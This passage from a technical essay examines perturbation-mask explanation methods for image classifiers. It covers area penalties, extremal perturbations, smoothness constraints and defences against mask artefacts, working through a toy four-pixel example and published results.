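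A deep network does not meet this condition. Replacing the product x₁·x₂ in the toy formula with max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), a rectified linear unit applied to a sum, leaves the classifier's output unchanged for all sixteen binary masks, so every ranking keeps its insertion and deletion scores. The blended output of M changes only slightly, from 0.574 to 0.56. For half of M it falls from 0.161 to 0.035, because 0.45 + 0.40 is less than 1 and the unit stays at zero. The average over random masks is still 0.161. The gradients for pixels 1 and 2 also vanish at half of M, although both pixels matter as much as before. A real network contains many such units, so its output on a half-faded photograph may be a poor estimate of its average output on sharp, partly replaced ones.

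Even if the blended image's output exactly matched the average over random masks, it would not equal the insertion score. Under M, independent draws keep just one half of the pair 26% of the time, and they include combinations that no step of the ranking produces. Drawing a single threshold between 0 and 1 and keeping every pixel whose map value is above it gives a closer match, because the sets then follow the ranking. The average output is then 0.63 for M, and it equals the insertion score of 0.65 if the map's values are evenly spaced at 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. But this needs several sharp images, which the single blend was meant to avoid.

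The optimisation can also stop at half-blended values. If the toy deletion game starts from the full image with λ = 0.15, pixels 1 and 2 always receive the same gradient, so their values fall together. They settle at about 0.21 each, although removing one pixel and keeping the other would give a lower objective. The resulting map ranks pixel 3 first and has a deletion score of 0.25, compared with a best possible score of 0.10. Any small difference between the two pixels would eventually drive their values apart, but a run with a fixed number of iterations may end before that happens.

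Fong and Vedaldi tested whether their masks depended on such intermediate values. They smoothed the finished masks, converted them to binary masks at thresholds from 0 to 0.95 and applied them to 5,000 photographs. The class probability fell quickly as the threshold rose, whether they replaced the pixels with a constant colour, noise or blur. The masks had therefore found regions that also mattered when the edits were sharp. However, the test evaluates each region as a whole, not the order of the pixels inside it.

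### A binary mask without a ranking

Pushing the mask towards 0 and 1 removes the half-blended pixels but also loses the ranking. In the toy example, the best preservation mask, (1, 1, 1, 0), selects a sensible set of three pixels but leaves them tied. Its insertion score ranges from 0.525 to 0.65, depending on how the sorting function breaks the tie. The surrogate has the same value for every order of the tied pixels, so further optimisation cannot determine their order.

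Fong and colleagues had this problem when they tested whether the highest point of each map lay on the right object. Their binary masks had "no well defined maximum point", so they summed masks of four different areas and smoothed the result.

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, show how quickly this happens without explicit rounding. Their method, SEAMS, looks for a small mask that keeps the classifier's output close to its original value. It rescales the mask to a set average, then clips values above 1, so raising one region lowers all the others. The finished mask is nearly binary, and all the clipped pixels have exactly the same value.

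In a test of SEAMS on 100 images, increasing the number of optimisation steps from 50 to 500 raised the average output over the whole removal curve from 64.9% to 68.3%. But when only the top 10% of pixels were kept, the output fell from 79.6% to 73.1%. The paper attributes the fall to sparser masks, which rank fewer pixels. In a separate, longer run on ten images, the average mask budget for preserving a class probability was about 1.5% of the image for ViT-B/16. A mask that small gives almost no information about which pixels should fill the rest of the top 10%.

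### What one blended image does well

Despite these problems, using a single blended image takes far less computation than using the sequence. Fong and Vedaldi's 300 iterations need 300 runs of the network, each with a backward pass. Computing one insertion score over every possible pixel count takes 50,176 runs, even without optimising anything. SEAMS took 4.9 seconds per image for 50 steps and 49.4 seconds for 500. Dabkowski and Gal reduced the computation per image further by training a second network to predict masks directly. After training on 250,000 images, it could process more than a hundred images per second.

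The resulting ranking can also score well. When Trędowicz and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, SEAMS kept an average output of 68.1% on ViT-B/16, compared with 61.9% for the best of nine other methods. Their comparison included other single-mask optimisers but no method that optimises a nested sequence, so it does not show how much the score suffers from optimising a single mask instead.

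Anyone can check a mask by applying it to the image and running the classifier. Fong and Vedaldi did this with a photograph of a truck in which another attribution method had highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box chosen from their own mask lowered it sharply. For an image labelled "chocolate sauce", their mask highlighted a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. They edited the photograph by hand and confirmed that removing the spoon weakened the prediction more than removing the jar. They suspected that the training images for that class contained more spoons than jars.

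A single mask also shows which small part of the image is enough for the prediction, or which small part the prediction cannot do without. Fong and colleagues point out that if a mask is the smallest one that reaches a given output, we also know that every smaller mask falls short. Gradient descent cannot guarantee that it has found the smallest mask, as the toy run that ended at (0, 0, 1, 0) shows, but someone could refute the claim that a mask is the smallest by finding a smaller one that reaches the same output.

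The answer depends on what replaces the removed area. Trędowicz and colleagues fill it with a mixture of blurred and distorted copies of the image, and they say their regions are sufficient only with that filling. They also warn against reading the masks as importance maps in the usual sense. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, one or two berries may be enough to preserve the prediction, so the mask leaves the others out. That meets the goal of the preservation game, but computing an insertion score still requires an order for the pixels of every berry.

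## Trivial maxima and the control of mask area

Without a penalty on the mask's size, neither the preservation game nor the deletion game has a useful answer. In the four-pixel image, the mask that keeps all four pixels gives the highest output, 1, and the mask that removes all four gives the lowest, 0. Each is a trivial maximum, a mask that optimises the surrogate objective but explains nothing. A map made from such a mask has the same value at every pixel, so it doesn't rank them.

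### Why keeping the whole image scores so well

Restoring more of an object usually raises the classifier's output, so an optimiser with no limit or penalty on mask area will tend to restore the whole image. If the classifier gives the original photograph a probability of 0.99, no mask can score more than 0.01 higher. An optimiser that starts from the full image also has only a small gradient to follow, because the derivative of a softmax probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. In the deletion game, removing everything takes the output close to its minimum, because a black or heavily blurred reference image rarely looks like the target object.

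However, part of an image can score higher than the whole. Fong and colleagues looked for the best mask of each size on a photograph of a porcupine and plotted the network's score against the share of the image kept. The score was higher with about 15% of the image kept than with all of it. Blurring a region covering about 20% of the image lowered the score roughly as much as blurring the whole photograph.

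The score is the logit, which has no upper limit, and some parts of a photograph can count against the class, so fading them out raises the score. The porcupine is one of many such cases. Of the 58 photographs in the paper's supplement, 56 have a mask that keeps 40% of the image or less and still matches the full image's score. Some of those gains may come from masks that provoke false responses in the network.

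For a real network, the full image is often not the best mask, but it scores well without any search, and the surrogate does not favour small masks over large ones. In a test on VGG16, Zhang and Mcmillan obtained an insertion score of 0.127 without the area term, and scores of 0.213 to 0.464 with a simple penalty on the mask's total at three different weights.

### A price for every pixel

That simple penalty, usually called the L1 penalty, is the term λ·Σᵢ mᵢ from the preservation game. It penalises each pixel by λ times its mask value mᵢ.

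The best mask in the toy image depends entirely on this price.

| λ | Preservation game keeps | Deletion game removes |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | all four pixels | pixels 3 and 4, and one of the pair |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | pixels 1, 2 and 3 | pixel 3 and one of the pair |
| 0.2 to 0.35 | pixels 1 and 2 | one of the pair |
| 0.35 to 0.7 | nothing | one of the pair |
| above 0.7 | nothing | nothing |

We can't tell from the classifier which row is right. Fong and colleagues object that the output, the mask's area and its smoothness are "not commensurate", so a weighted sum of them has no clear meaning, and there is no clear way to compare masks made with different weights. The same value of λ also has different effects in the two games. At λ = 0.5, the preservation game returns an empty mask, while the deletion game still finds half of the important pair.

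A λ that suits one photograph may not suit the next. With Fong and Vedaldi's usual λ in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, the penalty for removing the whole image is at most 0.078. That is small if the class probability starts at 0.9, but if it starts at 0.05, the penalty for removing the whole image is larger than any possible drop in probability. λ also varied a hundredfold within the paper, from 0.001 for the localisation tests to 0.00001 for one illustration.

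Dabkowski and Gal fix the exchange rate between area and class probability by convention, in a metric for finished maps. They take the tightest rectangle around the highlighted region, run the classifier on that crop alone, and compute log(a) − log(p), where a is the crop's share of the image and p is the class probability. Lower is better, and halving the area exactly offsets halving the probability. They count any crop below 5% as 5% to keep the metric stable. If we ignore the rectangles and apply the rule to the toy image, it picks pixels 1 and 2, which have the lowest a/p at 0.71, compared with 0.83 for the first three pixels, 1 for the full image and 1.25 for pixel 3 alone. Using the same rule for every photograph is an advantage, but someone who cares more about preserving the prediction could reasonably prefer another.

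The L1 penalty also skips some mask sizes. No λ in the table makes the preservation game keep exactly one pixel. The best outputs for zero, one and two pixels are 0, 0.2 and 0.7, so the first pixel adds 0.2 and the second adds 0.5. If λ is small enough for one pixel to score higher than none, two pixels score higher still. In general, no λ can select a size whose best output lies below the straight line between those of a smaller and a larger size, which happens whenever pixels matter mainly in combination.

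A larger λ also makes gradient descent more likely to miss the best mask, as it did from a start at 0.1 with λ = 0.15. At λ = 0.3, the best mask keeps pixels 1 and 2, but if both values start at 0.4, raising either one increases the output at a rate of only 0.28, which is less than λ, so the mask collapses to zero. Gradient descent keeps both pixels if their values start above 0.43. This is a good reason to start from the full image or, as Fong and Vedaldi did, from a disc that already works.

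Fong and Vedaldi also found that their method did not produce clear maps for very small objects, which they blamed on the L1 and smoothness penalties. They tested this with the pointing game, which counts a hit when the highest point of a map lies on an object of the right class. On about 20,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, their masks hit 37.5% of the time, compared with 27.9% for always pointing at the centre of the image and 51.0% for the best other method.

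### Fixing the area with an extremal perturbation

Fong and colleagues remove the exchange rate by deciding the area first and comparing only masks of that size. For an image of N pixels and a chosen fraction a, let

m_a = the mask with the highest output φ among smooth masks with Σᵢ mᵢ = a·N

They then choose a level φ₀ that the output must reach and look for the smallest area whose best mask reaches it:

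a* = the smallest a for which the output under m_a is at least φ₀

The mask at a* is called an extremal perturbation. In the toy image, it keeps pixels 1 and 2 when φ₀ = 0.7, and also keeps pixel 3 when φ₀ = 0.9.

To use gradient descent, they have to turn the area condition into a penalty. Penalising the difference between Σᵢ mᵢ and a·N would be easy, but the mask (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has exactly the area of two pixels without choosing any. Counting the values close to 1 would need a smooth form of counting, with a parameter of its own to tune. Their solution is to sort the mask values from smallest to largest and compare the sorted list s with the list r that a perfect binary mask would give, (1 − a)·N zeros followed by a·N ones:

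R_a(m) = Σₖ (sₖ − rₖ)²

For a = 1/2 and the mask (0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1), the sorted values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, and the target is 0, 0, 1, 1. The loss is 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.15, while a mask with all four values at 1/2 has a loss of 1. The gradient passes back to the pixels through the sorted values and pushes pixels 1 and 2 up towards 1 and pixels 3 and 4 down towards 0, whereas an L1 penalty would push all four down equally.

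The objective to maximise is then φ − λ·R_a(m). It again includes a weight λ, but here λ enforces the area condition. Fong and colleagues make λ as large as is numerically feasible, so that the mask meets the condition almost exactly, and they expect λ to have little influence on which mask is optimal.

Their main experiments use VGG16's logit for the labelled class and blur the removed pixels. For each area, they start with a mask of all ones and optimise it for 1,600 steps of stochastic gradient descent with momentum. λ starts at 300 and doubles a third and two thirds of the way through. They repeat this for six areas (5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), for a total of 9,600 steps, and set φ₀ to the logit of the untouched photograph. Zhang and Mcmillan timed the method at 33.5 seconds per map on an RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with 6.3 seconds for RISE.

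Fong and colleagues also applied the area loss to channels instead of pixels. They used the 528 channels of a middle layer of GoogLeNet, each of which responds to some learned feature, to find how few are enough to keep the class score. They raised λ from 0 to 1,500 over the first 150 of 300 steps. This seems safer than starting at full strength because the network's output can affect how the channels are ranked before the penalty dominates.

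### How well extremal perturbations score

Fong and colleagues evaluated their pixel masks with the pointing game on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007 and about 50,000 COCO images. The table shows the accuracy of some of the methods they compared, in per cent over all images.

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
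| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbation | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

Extremal perturbations came first in one of the table's four columns and second or third in the others. They beat RISE, the table's other image-masking method, in all four. But the masks in this test did not meet the definition of extremal. They were sums of masks for four preset areas, the smallest of which was 2.5% for VOC and 1.8% for COCO because COCO's objects are smaller. The choice of areas therefore still depended on the user's knowledge of the data.

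Zhang and Mcmillan compared extremal perturbations with Grad-CAM and RISE by insertion and deletion on 3,000 photographs. On VGG16, extremal perturbations had an insertion score of 0.473, slightly above Grad-CAM's 0.453 and RISE's 0.431. On ResNet50 they had 0.516, above RISE's 0.480 but below Grad-CAM's 0.563. Their deletion scores were worse than those of Grad-CAM and RISE on both networks. Controlling the area makes single masks competitive on insertion, but not better overall.

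### Would a smaller mask do?

An extremal perturbation is supposed to show that no smaller mask would suffice. This follows from the definitions if the optimiser finds the best mask at every area and the sweep covers every area. It applies only to masks smooth enough to belong to the permitted family.

The sweep covers six areas. If the 10% mask fails and the 20% mask succeeds, the smallest sufficient area could be anywhere from about 5,000 to about 10,000 pixels in an image of 224 by 224. The reported area is 20% for 27 of the 58 photographs in the supplement and 10% for another 17, so most of them have this factor-of-two uncertainty. The three photographs at 5% have no lower limit. The SEAMS masks were smaller still on average, though for a different network and target, so very small sufficient masks are at least plausible.

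A finer grid would fix that but take more computing. The problem with local search is harder to fix. In the toy image, suppose all four mask values start at 1 and λ is large. Because the values tie, the sorting function decides which pixels the loss compares with the zeros. If it keeps tied entries in their original order, pixel 1 comes first, then pixel 2. The penalty pushes the mask values of the pixels compared with zeros down much harder than the output pulls them up. The one-pixel run ends with pixel 4 (output about 0.1), the two-pixel run with pixels 3 and 4 (about 0.3), and the three-pixel run with pixels 2, 3 and 4 (about 0.3). Only the full image would reach 0.7 in the sweep, even though pixels 1 and 2 are enough.

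A run on a photograph is unlikely to fail in exactly this way, because smoothing ties each pixel to its neighbours. But the example shows that a large λ can determine which pixels are chosen before the output has any effect. The claim that λ barely matters therefore holds for the best mask, but not necessarily for the mask that descent finds.

If a mask reaches φ₀, its area is certainly sufficient. A failed run doesn't show that the area is too small, since another mask of the same area might reach φ₀. The sweep therefore gives an upper bound on the smallest sufficient area.

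Fong and colleagues report one result that seems to support the idea behind the method, that evidence builds up with area. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, a larger mask never scored lower than a smaller one when both were below a*. However, this test requires at least two areas below a*. With the six areas above, an image whose a* is 5% or 10% has no pair to compare and passes automatically. That applies to 20 of the 58 photographs in the supplement, and another 27 have just one pair. The test also covers only areas below a*, so it leaves out cases like the porcupine, where the score peaks and then falls.

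### Rewarding the kept and the removed parts together

Dabkowski and Gal's objective covers both the kept region and the rest of the image. Their loss, which the mask should minimise, is

L(m) = λ₁·(roughness of m) + λ₂·(average of m) − log φ(keep m) + λ₃·φ(keep 1 − m)^λ₄

"Keep 1 − m" means the image with the mask reversed, so the last term is the class probability after the important region is removed. The ImageNet experiments use λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 0.001, λ₃ = 5 and λ₄ = 0.3. The small exponent, λ₄, makes the loss sensitive to even slight evidence for the class in what remains. Lowering the remaining probability from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the loss by 0.63, about as much as raising the kept region's probability from 0.53 to 1.

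The two opposing requirements don't rule out the trivial maximum, because a mask of all ones keeps all the evidence and leaves none outside. The last term even tends to favour larger masks, since they remove more traces of the evidence. The area term counters this, but with these weights it can contribute at most 0.001. Something else must keep the masks small, possibly the way they trained their mask-predicting network. In 30% of cases they asked it for a class chosen as a fake label and applied only the area penalty, so that the correct output was an empty mask. They did this because the network otherwise ignored the requested class and always masked the dominant object.

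Fong and colleagues use a simpler hybrid, φ(keep m) − φ(keep 1 − m), together with their fixed area. The toy image shows what the second term adds. Multiplying out the products gives

φ(keep m) − φ(keep 1 − m) = 0.7·(m₁ + m₂) + 0.4·m₃ + 0.2·m₄ − 1

The product m₁·m₂ cancels, so pixels 1 and 2 have a derivative of 0.7 wherever the mask starts, even at zero. This is because removing either pixel from the outside region does damage there, even though restoring it alone inside would have no effect. With λ = 0.3 and a start at 0.4, the mask now keeps the pair instead of collapsing as before. The cancellation is exact only for products of two pixels. With larger groups the derivative again depends on the mask, though the second term still helps when most of the group is missing.

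### Normalising the mask to a fixed range

*Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023) instead builds the mask so that it cannot be all ones. It takes a weighted sum of the feature maps from one layer of the classifier, which are coarse grids that record where in the image each learned feature responds. It then enlarges the sum to the image's size and normalises it to a fixed range. Multiplying the image by this map gives the masked image, and the optimiser adjusts the weights separately for each image to make the class's logit as high as possible.

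Normalising a map so that it always reaches both 0 and 1 rules out a constant mask, but still allows a mask that is 0 at one pixel and 1 at the other 50,175. Opti-CAM's feature maps probably protect it more than the normalisation does, since a weighted sum of coarse grids can't single out one pixel. Zhang and colleagues discuss a trivial solution called Fake-CAM and propose an evaluation metric, average gain, in response to a flaw in two of the most common metrics. Fixing the mask's average, as SEAMS does, also excludes nearly complete masks, but again raises the question of which area is right.

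They also found in their experiments that how well a map locates objects, which the pointing game measures, does not necessarily match how well it explains the classifier. A difference of a few points in pointing accuracy is therefore weak evidence of which area control gives the more faithful map.

### No single right area

In the first version of their paper, Zhang and Mcmillan object that there is no principled way to choose one area for a mask. The photographs in the supplement support this. A mousetrap needs 5% of the image and a brain coral 60%, and two photographs of vultures need 20% and 80%. Replacing the fixed area with the threshold φ₀ still requires someone to choose how much of the output is enough. In the toy image, lowering φ₀ from 0.9 to 0.7 removes pixel 3 from the explanation.

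Fong and colleagues rightly point out that nobody needs to choose a single area, because the whole series of masks is informative. At 5% of the image, their masks often pick out the most distinctive part of an object, such as the fretboard of a banjo or the tusk of an elephant. By 20%, they tend to cover enough for the network to reach its full score. In photographs with several animals of the same kind, larger masks cover more of them. A single mask at 20% would not show the order in which these parts appear.

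The series of masks does not automatically rank the pixels, though. In the toy image, the best preservation masks for one, two, three and four pixels keep {3}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and everything, so pixel 3 is missing from the second mask. Adding the four masks gives the map (3, 3, 3, 1), in which the first three pixels tie, just as they do in the single mask (1, 1, 1, 0). The hybrid objective does better here, because its best masks keep either pixel 1 or pixel 2, then {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and everything. If the first mask keeps pixel 1, they add up to (4, 3, 2, 1), which has the best possible insertion score. This is partly luck, because Fong and colleagues optimise the mask for each area independently, and neither objective requires a larger mask to contain the smaller ones.

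## Masks that trigger false responses, and smoothness constraints

Masks of the same area can change an image in different ways. A mask that keeps 20% of the pixels can keep them in one patch over the object, or scatter them so that the original and the reference image together form a pattern that neither contains alone. If the classifier responds to that pattern, the mask scores well on the surrogate without having kept or removed real evidence for the class. Researchers call such patterns artefacts or adversarial evidence, after adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberately chosen changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer.

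The four-pixel image needs only one extra term to show this. Put the pixels in a row and add a unit that detects stripes:

φ = 0.7·x₁·x₂ + 0.2·x₃ + 0.1·x₄ + 0.8·max(0, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ − 1)

The new term is zero for fifteen of the sixteen binary masks, including those that produce the all-white original image and the black reference. The exception is (1, 0, 1, 0), which produces white, black, white, black and raises the output from 0.2 to 1.0. The mask that keeps the important pair, (1, 1, 0, 0), still gives 0.7, so the striped mask has the highest output when the area is fixed at two pixels. The insertion score does not prevent this error, because it is now higher for the ranking 3, 1, 2, 4 (0.775) than for 1, 2, 3, 4 (0.65).

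### Swirls on a cup and marks in the sky

This also happens with real networks. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi optimised deletion masks on photographs that GoogLeNet had classified correctly with high confidence. One mask, optimised jointly over constant, noise and blur replacements, added highly structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and GoogLeNet no longer classified the photograph correctly. Another mask, which used a constant colour as the replacement, left a pole intact and added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky. Anyone who took that mask as an explanation would conclude that the network had relied on the sky.

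A mask can trigger a false response while barely changing how the image looks. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph that a classifier confidently labels "tabby cat". After a mask alters the photograph almost imperceptibly, the classifier no longer gives that label.

Gradient descent finds such masks easily because it has a separate derivative for every mask value. Thousands of tiny changes, each in the direction that moves the output most, can add up to a large effect. Adversarial attacks use the same computation.

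A mask can only mix the original with the reference, so the patterns it can create depend on how the two differ. A flat colour or random noise differs from the photograph almost everywhere, so the mask can create hard colour contrasts wherever they help. A blurred copy has nearly the same local colours as the original, so the mask can remove fine detail but add little contrast. In a clear sky, the original and its blurred copy are almost identical, so mixing them changes almost nothing.

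The drawback of blur is that it leaves evidence in place. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) used entropy to measure how evenly networks spread their probability over 1,000 classes. Entropy reaches 6.91 when all classes are equally likely. For VGG16, it averaged 1.06 on ordinary photographs, 4.83 on heavily blurred ones and 6.31 on a uniform image of the mean colour. For ResNet50, the averages were 0.67, 3.22 and 5.09. Both networks therefore still got some information about the content of the heavily blurred photographs.

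### Total variation, coarse masks and jitter

The most common defence is to penalise rough masks. The total-variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values:

λ₂ · Σ |mᵢ − mⱼ|^β, over all pairs of neighbouring pixels i and j

Dabkowski and Gal square the differences (β = 2), while Fong and Vedaldi use β = 3. In the toy image with β = 2, the striped mask has three jumps of size 1 and the correct mask has one. If λ₂ = 0.2, the striped mask scores 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the correct mask scores 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The softer mask (1, 0.9, 0.1, 0) scores higher still, at 0.65 − 0.13 = 0.52. An exponent above 1 penalises one abrupt jump more than several small steps of the same total height, so the penalty favours blurred edges.

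The same exponent makes the penalty weak against faint patterns. A mask of 28 by 28 values, the size Fong and Vedaldi used, has 1,512 neighbouring pairs. With their λ₂ of 0.01, a checkerboard of zeros and ones incurs a penalty of about 15, far more than any change in a probability could offset. For a checkerboard that alternates between 1 and 0.99, the penalty is only 0.000015. A nearly invisible pattern like the one on the cat photograph could therefore incur almost no penalty. The penalty also did not prevent the marks in the sky, which appeared in a mask made with Fong and Vedaldi's default penalty weights and exponent.

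Their second defence is to use a coarse mask, which they enlarge eightfold and then smooth with a Gaussian blur that has a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If the coarse values alternate between 0 and 1 from one column to the next, the resulting stripes keep less than a fifth of their contrast. Unlike the penalty, this smoothing weakens faint and strong patterns by the same proportion.

The third is random jitter. At each step the optimiser shifts the mask by zero to three pixels, and the objective becomes the average output over these shifts. An artefact that works only when exactly aligned with the edges in the photograph loses most of its effect when it moves, whereas a mask over a whole face still covers most of the face. Jitter therefore relies on the evidence being much larger than the shift, which is not the case in the toy image. If pixels that leave one end of the row re-enter at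 the other, a one-pixel shift cuts the striped mask's output from 1.0 to 0.1 and the correct mask's from 0.7 to 0.2, so the striped mask still has the better average.

These defences reduced the problem but did not remove it. In the supplement to their later work on extremal perturbations, Fong and colleagues note that some of the 2017 masks miss the object completely or have an unnatural speckled texture. They think the trade-off between the area and smoothness penalties is probably part of the reason.

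### A new reference at every step

An artefact that depends on the contrast between the photograph and the reference should fail when the reference changes. Dabkowski and Gal therefore choose replacements at random, and Zhang and Mcmillan use a new random solid colour at each gradient step so that the optimiser cannot adapt to one background.

For the toy image, let the reference be a uniform grey r, drawn at random between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The striped mask now produces the image (1, r, 1, r), and the stripe unit is active only when r is below 0.5. The average output is 0.80 for the striped mask and 0.85 for the correct pair, so randomising the reference reverses the result obtained with black alone.

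Dabkowski and Gal say only that random colours and noise make a reliable artefact "slightly harder" to produce, and Zhang and Mcmillan's results support this. Without a further constraint, all 100 maps that Zhang and Mcmillan checked for fragmentation broke into scattered pieces. The largest connected patch held on average 2.4% of the pixels in the top-ranked fifth of the image.

Dabkowski and Gal also require their mask-predicting network to work for many images, which leaves it less room to exploit the peculiarities of a single one. They concede that it could in theory still produce adversarial masks. Their metric uses a rectangular crop because a crop cannot contain a pattern drawn by the mask.

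### Masks that cannot change abruptly

Instead of penalising masks that aren't smooth, Fong and colleagues allow only smooth ones. The optimiser adjusts an auxiliary mask m̄ on a coarse grid, and a fixed operation turns it into the smooth, full-size mask m. Ordinary blurring could do this, but it flattens peaks, and the area constraint needs values close to 0 and 1. For example, blurring with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 turns a single 1 among zeros into 1/2.

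They use max-convolution instead:

m(u) = max over v of k(u − v) · m̄(v)

Here u and v are positions in the image, and k is a kernel, a bump with height 1 at its centre that falls away with distance. Each auxiliary value sets the height of one bump, and the mask follows the upper outline of all the bumps. If k is 1 at the centre, 0.5 one pixel away and 0 beyond that, a single 1 among zeros becomes 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, so the peak keeps its full height.

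They also prove that m never changes faster than the kernel does. Suppose the bump centred on v sets the mask's height at u. The same bump also reaches a second position u′, so m(u′) is at least k(u′ − v)·m̄(v). The drop from u to u′ is then at most

m̄(v) · [k(u − v) − k(u′ − v)]

Since m̄(v) ≤ 1, this is at most the amount the kernel decreases between those two positions. Fong and colleagues give the full proof in the supplement.

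For the toy image, the example kernel limits the difference between neighbouring mask values to 0.5. Neither x₁ − x₂ nor x₃ − x₄ can then exceed 0.5, so the stripe unit stays at zero for every mask in the family. This constraint needs no penalty weight, but it also rules out the sharp mask (1, 1, 0, 0), whose nearest equivalent is (1, 1, 0.5, 0). It excludes only abrupt patterns, so a smooth mask can still trigger a false response if the network responds falsely to a gentle gradation.

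In their experiments, the bump is flat up to a distance of 1 and then decays. The printed formula appears to lack a minus sign, since without one the kernel would grow with distance. With the sign restored, the profile beyond distance 1 is exp(−(z − 1)²/4). Its steepest slope is about 0.43 per unit of distance, so a mask needs at least 2.3 units to go from 0 to 1.

An exact maximum causes trouble for gradient descent because only the winning bump at each position receives a gradient. Fong and colleagues therefore use a smooth maximum, a weighted average in which larger values get exponentially larger weights:

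smax(f) = Σ f·exp(f/T) / Σ exp(f/T)

As the temperature T approaches 0, this becomes the exact maximum, and as T grows it approaches the plain average. They set 1/T to about 20. If two bumps have heights of 0.50 and 0.45 at the same position, the result is 0.487, and the lower bump receives about 7% of the gradient instead of none. The proof covers the exact maximum, so the masks they compute satisfy the guarantee only approximately.

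Combined with the area constraint, the smooth family also encourages compact regions, as Fong and colleagues point out. A smooth mask must take intermediate values wherever it passes from 0 to 1, and the area loss penalises these values, so masks with short boundaries have a lower loss.

### What smoothness costs

A penalty on roughness is approximately proportional to the length of the mask's boundary. Two separate, equal squares have a total boundary about 41% longer than one square of the same combined area, so the penalty favours a single region even when the photograph contains two animals. Fong and colleagues found that the 2017 masks consistently formed one connected region and could not pick out several objects of the same class, while their own masks could. The comparison used VGG16 for the new masks and GoogLeNet for the old ones, so part of the difference may come from the networks.

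Smoothness also limits resolution. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) compared mask explanations on a ResNet18 classifier. Pixel masks without smoothness constraints created many artificial edges, while the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues created almost none. But the smooth masks left many irrelevant features in place, and on a photograph of a throne they gave only a very rough location.

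This matters most when the evidence is very small. Wagner and colleagues tested their pixel-level method on 89 photographs of the retina, where the earliest signs of diabetic eye disease are red dots that may cover only a few pixels. Their method detected these dots with a sensitivity of 86%, against 50% for an earlier method based on coarse activation maps, when both had to overlap half of the marked area. The coarse method did better for haemorrhages, with a sensitivity of 97.2% against 90.5%.

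### Blocking gradients inside the network

FGVis, by Wagner and colleagues, gives every pixel its own mask value in each of the three colour channels, or 150,528 values for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. It limits which internal features the optimiser can use instead of applying a smoothness penalty.

The units inside a network respond to features such as edges and object parts. FGVis first runs the original image x through the network and records each unit's activation hᵢ(x). The activation on the blended image z should then lie between zero and that recorded value:

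min(0, hᵢ(x)) ≤ hᵢ(z) ≤ max(0, hᵢ(x))

A feature absent from a location in the original image should not appear there in the blended image, and a feature that was present should not grow stronger. During backpropagation, the method therefore sets the gradient through a unit to zero whenever the unit's activation lies outside its allowed range. It leaves the forward computation unchanged, because clamping the activations would change the model being explained. The rule applies after every nonlinearity except the final classification layer and has no parameter to tune.

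The stripe unit's activation on the original toy image is 0, so the only value it is permitted is 0. At the mask (1, 0.4, 1, 0.2), its activation is 0.4. Without the rule, the derivatives for pixels 2 and 4 are −0.1 and −0.7, so an optimiser that raises the output will darken both pixels and complete the stripes. With the rule, the derivatives are 0.7 and 0.1, so the optimiser restores pixel 2.

Zhang and Mcmillan note that the rule also blocks updates that would bring an activation back into range. Their own filter, ClipGrad, allows these updates. Because the rule always lets activations fall towards zero, the optimiser can still raise a class's probability by suppressing features that count against that class.

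### Asking for an explanation of a black image

To test the defence, Wagner and colleagues tried to generate explanations for objects that were not in the image. They used an entirely black image and optimised a mask for each of 998 ImageNet classes to make the network predict that class. They excluded the class that the network already predicted for the black image and the class it predicted at the starting point of the optimisation. Each mask started near zero and had no area penalty, which made it easier for the optimiser to succeed.

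The reference is zero in the networks' normalised input, which corresponds to the mean colour of the training data, a grey. A mask can therefore produce a dark colour picture from a black image by mixing black with grey separately in each colour channel. If the reference were also black, x − R would be zero at every pixel and the mask would have no effect.

The table gives the share of the 998 classes that the optimiser managed to produce.

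| Network | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 0.0% |
| VGG16 | 100% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 0.1% |
| ResNet50 | 100% | 0.0% |

A rate of 0.1% means one class in 1,000. Without the defence, the optimiser could trigger a false "iguana" response to a black image, using a mask so faint that the authors amplified it tenfold for display.

Results on real photographs were similar. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, the researchers targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability. The undefended optimiser succeeded every time on all four networks, while the defended one succeeded on two images with VGG16 and on none with the others. On a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, the undefended mask made the network predict "limousine" with a probability of 1. With "agama" as the target, the undefended explanation was much sparser than the defended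 one, and the researchers suspect that artefacts had replaced part of the real evidence. A small mask alone therefore doesn't show that an explanation is good.

The black-image test detects methods that can create evidence for a class that isn't in the image, and Zhang and Mcmillan later adapted it for their own optimiser. Passing the test doesn't show that a method ranks pixels well when real evidence is present, since a method that always returned an empty mask would also pass.

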